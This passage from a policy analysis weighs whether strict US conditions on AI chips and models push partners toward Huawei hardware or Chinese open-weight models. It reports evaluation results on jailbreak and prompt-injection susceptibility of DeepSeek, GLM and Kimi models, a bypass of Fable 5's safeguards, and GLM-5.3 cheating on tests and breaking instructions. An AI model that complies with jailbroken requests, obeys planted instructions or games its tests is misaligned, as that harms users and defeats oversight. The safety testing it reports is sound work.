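Huawei offered Egypt the 950DT. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026) ranks this chip above the 910C, but McGuire found from Huawei's published plans that it has less total processing performance. Both could be right, since a chip's memory can make it better for some work even if it is slower by that measure. According to those plans, Huawei will not have a chip that beats Nvidia's H200 until late 2027, and Nvidia already sells much better chips than the H200.

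A large gap in performance matters less when the buyer doesn't need much computing power. Azzam thought 2,008 chips could support medium-sized government and business applications. That should be enough to identify faces and number plates, so Huawei is a real substitute in the surveillance part of the tender.

Supply is a bigger problem, although estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 vary widely:

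- The US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips.
- People familiar with Huawei's plans expected it to make 300,000 to 400,000.
- The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make up to 1.5 million of the main silicon parts, called dies, but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory.

McGuire also tested a figure of 800,000, meant to be generous to Huawei. The estimates are hard to compare because Huawei also had nearly three million dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for it in breach of export controls.

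According to The Exchange Asia's *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia*, demand inside China was above a million chips a year. On any of these estimates, Huawei could not satisfy its customers at home.

Whether Huawei can replace Nvidia therefore depends on the size of the order. Huawei could supply Egypt if Beijing wanted it to, since the 2,008 chips would be only 0.4 per cent of the Ascend 950s in McGuire's middle forecast for 2026. Supplying Abu Dhabi's G42 would have taken a large share of China's own chips, because the 35,000 GB300s that Washington approved for it have about as much processing power as half of all the AI chips Huawei made in China in 2025.

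### The cost of moving from Nvidia to Ascend

Most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which does not run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's own system is called CANN. A team that switches to CANN has to install Huawei's versions of the standard AI tools and rewrite any routines it wrote specially for Nvidia's chips. It then has to check that its models still give the same results and tune them to run fast enough. Far fewer engineers know CANN, so help is harder to find.

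Much of this cost is the same however many chips the buyer installs. In a hypothetical case where the work costs $3 million, it adds $10,000 per chip to a system equal to 300 Nvidia chips, but only $100 per chip to one equal to 30,000. A small buyer with a lot of Nvidia software therefore has a strong reason to stay with Nvidia.

Egypt's government may have little such software to move. Huawei and iFlytek were also offering finished applications, and iFlytek's model already runs on Ascend chips, so the sellers would have done most of the work of adapting the software. Several openly released Chinese models also run on Ascend chips. The work of switching would fall mainly on Egyptian universities and start-ups that had learned to use CUDA. Like the first buyers of armed drones, the government could choose a Chinese product without first giving up an American one.

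Azzam warned that switching from Huawei to another supplier later could mean rebuilding some systems, though he said the same could happen with a Western supplier. This supports Stout's argument that a first sale makes the next one easier, and the argument applies equally to Nvidia.

Buying Ascend chips also carries a legal risk. The BIS warning of May 2025 named the 910B, which Huawei offered as an option for 600 of Egypt's chips. It did not name the newer 950 series, so the risk of buying those chips is less clear. Azzam pointed out that tighter American rules could also interrupt deliveries or updates after the centre opened. These threats make leaving American suppliers less attractive, but they may also persuade some governments that depending on Washington is risky.

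### Huawei's other offers abroad

In 2025 Huawei offered its older 910B chips to buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. CIOTech Outlook's *Huawei targets AI chip deals in emerging ME & SEA markets now* (2025) reported that the quantities were in the low thousands and that nobody had committed to buy. Huawei also offered remote access to CloudMatrix, a larger system in China that runs on the better 910C, which let it seek foreign customers without exporting scarce chips.

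Malaysia came closest to a public commitment. According to theCUBE Research, it announced a national AI system using Huawei chips in 2025 but quickly distanced itself from the plan, while insisting on its right to set its own policy. An announcement is therefore weak evidence of a sale. The retreat may have been due to American pressure, technical doubts or confusion within the government.

Stan reports that Huawei has since considered selling the 950 series in Latin America. But by late August 2026, after more than a year of trying, it had no confirmed export of Ascend chips anywhere, and no confirmed sale appears to have followed by early December.

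This record mostly supports McGuire, who argued in December 2025 that Huawei could not spare chips for large projects abroad. The Egyptian bid is some evidence against this view. In 2025 Huawei would offer foreign buyers only its second-best chip, but in 2026 it offered Egypt its best. As far as is known, China had not received large numbers of American chips in the meantime, so McGuire's argument that H200 sales would free Ascend chips for export doesn't explain the change. Higher production could explain it, and so could a decision in Beijing to accept shortages at home to gain a foothold abroad.

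Critics of controls have stronger evidence for China than for Egypt. dig.watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market* reports that, according to an Nvidia spokesperson, controls had left the company "effectively out of the China datacenter market", which now belonged to competitors such as Huawei. Nvidia has an interest in saying so, but the loss of that market is real, and it gives Huawei money and experience. The evidence does not include an example of a foreign government buying Huawei's chips as a result.

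### Whether a Huawei system would be less safe

TheCUBE Research cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia intercept communications and track political opponents. The Journal found no evidence that Huawei's leaders or Beijing had directed this. The technicians' conduct is still a good reason to think that a sale by Huawei and iFlytek could lead to abuse, especially since their offer connects cameras to a national population database.

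But Huawei's bid supports the backfire claim only if its system would be worse than an American one sold without conditions. The Egyptian government could use unrestricted Nvidia chips to watch the same people with another company's software. Huawei's bid is probably more dangerous because it includes the software and staff to run it, so Egypt could start sooner. That harm comes more from the software and staff than from the chips, and an American licence that limited surveillance would reduce it only if Egypt accepted the limit and someone checked that Egypt complied.

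A Huawei data centre in Cairo would not add to the other danger, that American computing power will pass to China. Most American chip controls are meant to prevent that transfer, so losing this sale might not undermine their purpose.

### What Egypt gained from having two bidders

Egypt seems to have gained from the competition before choosing a supplier. American companies had shown little interest in it, and then the State Department began recruiting three of the largest for a single small project. A rival offer helps a buyer even if the buyer never accepts it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an American data centre is worth $100 million to Egypt. With no other offer, Egypt would pay up to that amount. If Huawei makes an offer that would leave Egypt $30 million better off, the most an American seller can charge falls to $70 million. Egypt could ask for weaker conditions instead of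 a lower price.

The Nvidia announcement is only weak evidence that this happened. It came two weeks after Bloomberg's report, but companies rarely agree on a $1 billion project in two weeks, and Cassava had said in March 2025 that it planned to take its Nvidia-based centres to Egypt. Huawei's bid may have affected the timing of the announcement without causing the project.

Egypt is also likely to keep both suppliers. The Belfer Center describes its foreign policy as "strategic partnership without strategic alignment". Hamzawy (2026), in *The Two Key Takeaways From Xi's Egypt Visit*, similarly expects Egypt to diversify in military and technology matters without binding itself to one great power, as it has already done with fighter jets and drones. If Huawei wins the government contract while Cassava builds its Nvidia centre, Egypt will have diversified, and American companies may have lost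 a sale they had shown little interest in. If Washington drops a safeguard to keep Huawei out, the bid will have weakened American export conditions even though Egypt bought no Ascend chips.

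## Openly released Chinese models as an alternative

Huawei can sell abroad only the chips that Beijing is willing to spare. Chinese AI models face no such shortage, because the leading developers publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. If American conditions drive partners to Chinese suppliers, the effect should be easiest to find in the use of these models, because they are also cheap.

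### Why models are easier to switch than chips or jets

An open-weight model is a set of files. GLM-5.3, which the Beijing company Z.ai announced in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At one byte per parameter, it takes up about 320 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Another copy costs almost nothing, so Z.ai can supply a thousand governments as easily as one. Its MIT licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the files without asking. Once a government has downloaded the model, Z.ai can't take the files back, and the government doesn't need spare parts to keep using them.

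Running an openly released Chinese model still requires hardware. Just holding GLM-5.3 in memory takes at least three of Nvidia's H200 chips, so a government may well run a Chinese model on American chips and remain subject to the conditions on them. But conditions on only three chips are hard to enforce, and a buyer can also pay a cloud company to run the model.

Changing models is also easy. Platforms such as OpenRouter offer many models through one connection, so a developer can often replace an American model with a Chinese one by editing a line of code and checking that the results are still good. Developers can switch back or use both just as easily, so much of the apparent switching in this market is probably diversification.

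Switches to openly released Chinese models are hard to count because a ministry can download one without signing a contract or telling anyone why. If Saudi Arabia had bought a Russian reactor, people would have noticed. A lack of known switches is therefore weaker evidence that strict conditions don't push partners away than it was in the nuclear trade.

### How far the open models trail

Researchers usually express the gap in months. They combine each model's results on many tests into one score, then find when an American model first reached the best open model's current score. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, uses a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. For a model that solves a task half the time, that would raise the success rate to 91 per cent.

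In the most recent estimate of the gap between open and closed models, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of the research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model at hacking tasks and matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute had estimated the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months.

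Estimates of the gap in general ability vary more. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, while DeepSeek said three to six months. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference, as some scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrate. The three American models in the table were already in use when GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026.

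| Test (score out of 100) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known browser flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PhD-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |

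GLM-5.2 was about level with the American models on science questions and on school competition mathematics, where every model was close to full marks. Its score on the rewriting test, which CAISI keeps private so that developers can't train their models on it, was about half that of Mythos Preview. A government that wants a model to answer letters or translate documents would hardly notice the gap, but it would matter a good deal to a central bank that wants to find flaws in its software before criminals do.

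The gap in hacking ability then narrowed quickly. In July, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 32 per cent on the browser test, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 on the same run, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI also had each model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average, Kimi K3 to step 17 and the best American models to step 28.5. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

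### Who uses Chinese models, and why

In the second week of June 2026, the four most-used models on OpenRouter came from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, adds that Chinese open models are popular in many developing countries because they offer a good trade-off between price and performance. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro (a token is a word or part of one), while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5, its best public model at the time.

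OpenRouter's ranking covers only one platform, whose users are mostly developers who shop around. Other figures are much lower. Fortune (2026) reported that 6.1 per cent of American businesses spending on AI were paying for services that offer open and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5 per cent in January. Such services also offer models that aren't Chinese. Downloads also vary between models. According to CAISI, a month after its release in 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss.

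Few national projects are publicly known to be built on Chinese models. The clearest example is Sea-Lion, a family of models for South-east Asian languages from AI Singapore, a government-funded programme. In November 2025 AI Singapore released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen, after earlier versions built on models from Meta and Google. It said it chose Qwen because Qwen's training covered 119 languages and dialects, and because the resulting model could run on a good laptop. Fear of American terms is an unlikely motive, since the Meta and Google models were also free to download. AI Singapore diversified its suppliers, keeping its Google-based version available. HUMAIN also used suppliers from both countries, commissioning its Arabic model from MiniMax while buying American chips.

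Most users seem to have chosen Chinese models because they cost less or suited the job, and would probably have chosen them even if the American models had come with no conditions. This weakens the claim that strict conditions push partners toward less careful suppliers.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

American developers have restricted some of their best models, and foreign governments badly wanted one of them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. The launch partners it named, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, were all American. More than 40 other organisations got access.

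European officials objected to being left out. In late April, Germany's central bank called on the EU to demand access, arguing that European banks could not otherwise test their defences realistically, The Next Web reported. Anthropic turned down EU regulators, according to Semafor, but three Japanese banks reportedly got access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. Anthropic also refused a think tank linked to the Chinese government, according to Nihon Wire's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Think Tank's Request for Access* (2026).

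In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that Samsung and NATO were among them. There is no public sign that any organisation chose a Chinese model rather than meet these conditions. But Anthropic chose whom to invite, and it presumably chose organisations that could comply.

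The US government then imposed a much harsher restriction. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse. Three days later, after learning of a way round the safeguards, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it could comply only by cutting off every customer, and it disputed that the problem justified a recall. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day with extra limits on security questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

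For 19 days, every American partner lost access to a leading American model without warning. Access was refused outright rather than made conditional, which gave critics strong evidence that relying on American technology is risky. Chinese developers took advantage of this. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that same week, saying that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment", and Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 per cent in a day.

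Partner governments mostly looked to alternatives other than Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that European politicians called for faster development of European models, and that many named the French company Mistral. Mistral had already been talking to European banks about its own security model. OpenAI offered the EU its latest model, and Japan suggested that it might also turn to OpenAI. In South Korea, the founder of Upstage, a local developer, called for the country to become as self-reliant as possible. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Gordon that companies and governments would explore "capable Chinese open-source models", but only alongside Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere.

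There appears to be no public case of a government adopting a Chinese model after seeking Mythos and failing to get it. OpenRouter's ranking isn't evidence of one either, because the week it covers was almost over when the order arrived on Friday evening. The only named organisation known to have used a Chinese model for defence is Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models. It used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

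This record is less reassuring than it looks because nobody outside a central bank can see what it runs on its own computers, and because no Chinese model could replace Mythos Preview in the spring. By the end of August, less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced, the banks could download a Chinese substitute, GLM-5.3. A partner that is refused an American model today could switch to a Chinese one, and the evidence from April to July can't show whether it would.

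Ordinary conditions on Fable 5 may also matter more over time than one dramatic order. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards. It admits that this "carries real costs for us with customers". Users have complained that the safeguards block legitimate work. A bank with strict privacy rules could avoid both problems by running an open model itself, though it is unknown how many have done so.

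### Whether the Chinese developers are less careful

Published safety frameworks suggest that Chinese developers are less careful than the leading American ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ for safety, OpenAI a C, and DeepSeek and Z.ai an F. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities. Meta and xAI got a D, so not all American suppliers are careful. The institute also warned that its method favours companies that publish information, which is less common in China, where the law already regulates AI services and companies depend less on voluntary rules.

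Tests of the models themselves are more useful than documents. They agree on the direction, but the gap in safeguards depends heavily on the model:

- In 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's models against American ones. With a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. As an agent, it was on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in its material, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.
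- In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with such tricks, and that none of 31 published attacks could hijack it. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks without stating a bad purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did.
- The same month, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks in the British and American tests.
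- In September 2026 Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple methods, which all failed against its own protected models, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*.

Each of these testers has some interest in the results. Anthropic competes with Z.ai. CAISI belongs to the same department that writes American chip controls, although its mixed verdict on GLM-5.2 suggests it was not simply looking for faults. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a private security company, also found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks and that it broke instructions in separate tests. British and Japanese government testers have reported similar growth in hacking ability, so the case for concern doesn't depend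 on American testers alone.

The comparison also mixes up nationality and openness. An American developer that keeps its model on its own computers can screen requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. CAISI tested the American models with these protections on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where the only protection was the refusals that Z.ai had trained into the model. That is the right test of a downloaded model, but it may understate the safety of the service that Z.ai sells directly. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain or edit them until the refusals disappear. OpenAI's gpt-oss has the same weakness, and the White House's voluntary review of powerful models reportedly doesn't cover open ones, wherever they come from.

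In a September 2025 paper in Nature, DeepSeek's researchers rated the built-in safety of their R1 model as moderate, about level with an older OpenAI model, and said that a separate filter made R1 safer. The filter runs on DeepSeek's service, so a user who downloads the weights has to add one. The same month, an official Chinese framework for AI safety warned that open release could make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, had already published a framework for managing the most serious risks.

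Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3 than developers usually are with open releases. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said the model was so good at exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. It first gave access to a small group of partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly delayed an open release for safety before. But after the two weeks, anyone could have the model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still make organisations register to use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

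### What one more user adds to the danger

China's sale of armed drones to the Emirates created risk by giving them drones they would otherwise have lacked. A partner that adopts GLM-5.3 creates much less risk, because criminals can download the same files whether or not a German bank uses them. The extra harm from the bank's decision falls mostly on the bank, which may get a model that is easier to hijack, and on the people it serves. The effect on users also depends on their language, since CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. More users may also help a Chinese developer raise money and improve its next model, although those who download the weights for free pay it nothing.

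In the break-even calculation, Ra is close to R0 for a well-meaning partner, so even a high rate of switching would do limited harm. Ra may be well above R0 for a government that wants to attack its opponents' computers, because an American developer could cut off that government's access, while Z.ai could not.

Open models also reduce how much harm a condition can prevent. If a restriction on an American model prevents 10 units of harm a month, and an equally capable open model appears after five months, the restriction prevents at most 50 units, because the people it was meant to stop can then use the open model. In early June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai published one in less than three.

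A five-month delay can still be valuable, but only to the extent that defenders use it. Project Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the programme's early weeks, and each one they fixed before August was one fewer for users of GLM-5.3 to exploit. According to Anthropic, checking and fixing flaws had become the main difficulty because it took longer than finding them.

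Supporters of open release argue that it helps defenders more than attackers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a criminal group, unlike a hospital, can change its methods in a week. If Delangue is right, a partner that moves to an open Chinese model for defence could be safer than if it waited for permission to use an American one.

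### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power to its export controls. It would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of 26, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026), a report in Chinese state media. Of the 40, 23 are AI technologies, including ones for models, agents and computing clusters. The bans would cover core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data, and for agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The ministries' reasons included preventing "misuse and abuse" (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*), which is much the same reason American officials give for their controls.

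How the rules affect a partner would depend on how it gets the model. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers installing a model abroad if the model contains restricted technology, but not using one over the internet. It exempts technology already made public through open releases or papers, and gives other open-source exports a simpler licence. GLM-5.3 would therefore stay available. A custom system that a Chinese company installs in a foreign ministry's data centre, like the one Huawei and iFlytek offered Egypt, might need Beijing's permission.

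The exemption protects models that are already public better than it protects future ones. Even a simple licence lets Beijing refuse or delay, and a developer can keep its next model closed. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warned in November that the proposals could affect foreign companies' access to key technologies. A partner that moved to Chinese models to avoid needing American permission could keep the version it had downloaded, but that version would be well out of date within a year because the frontier is moving so fast.

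The draft is not evidence that China will ask partners for safety guarantees. Its bans concern Chinese data and Chinese defence more than what a foreign buyer does with a model, and its open-source exemption covers the models that worry foreign testers most. Even so, a buyer comparing the two countries can no longer assume that the Chinese supplier will never restrict what it sells.
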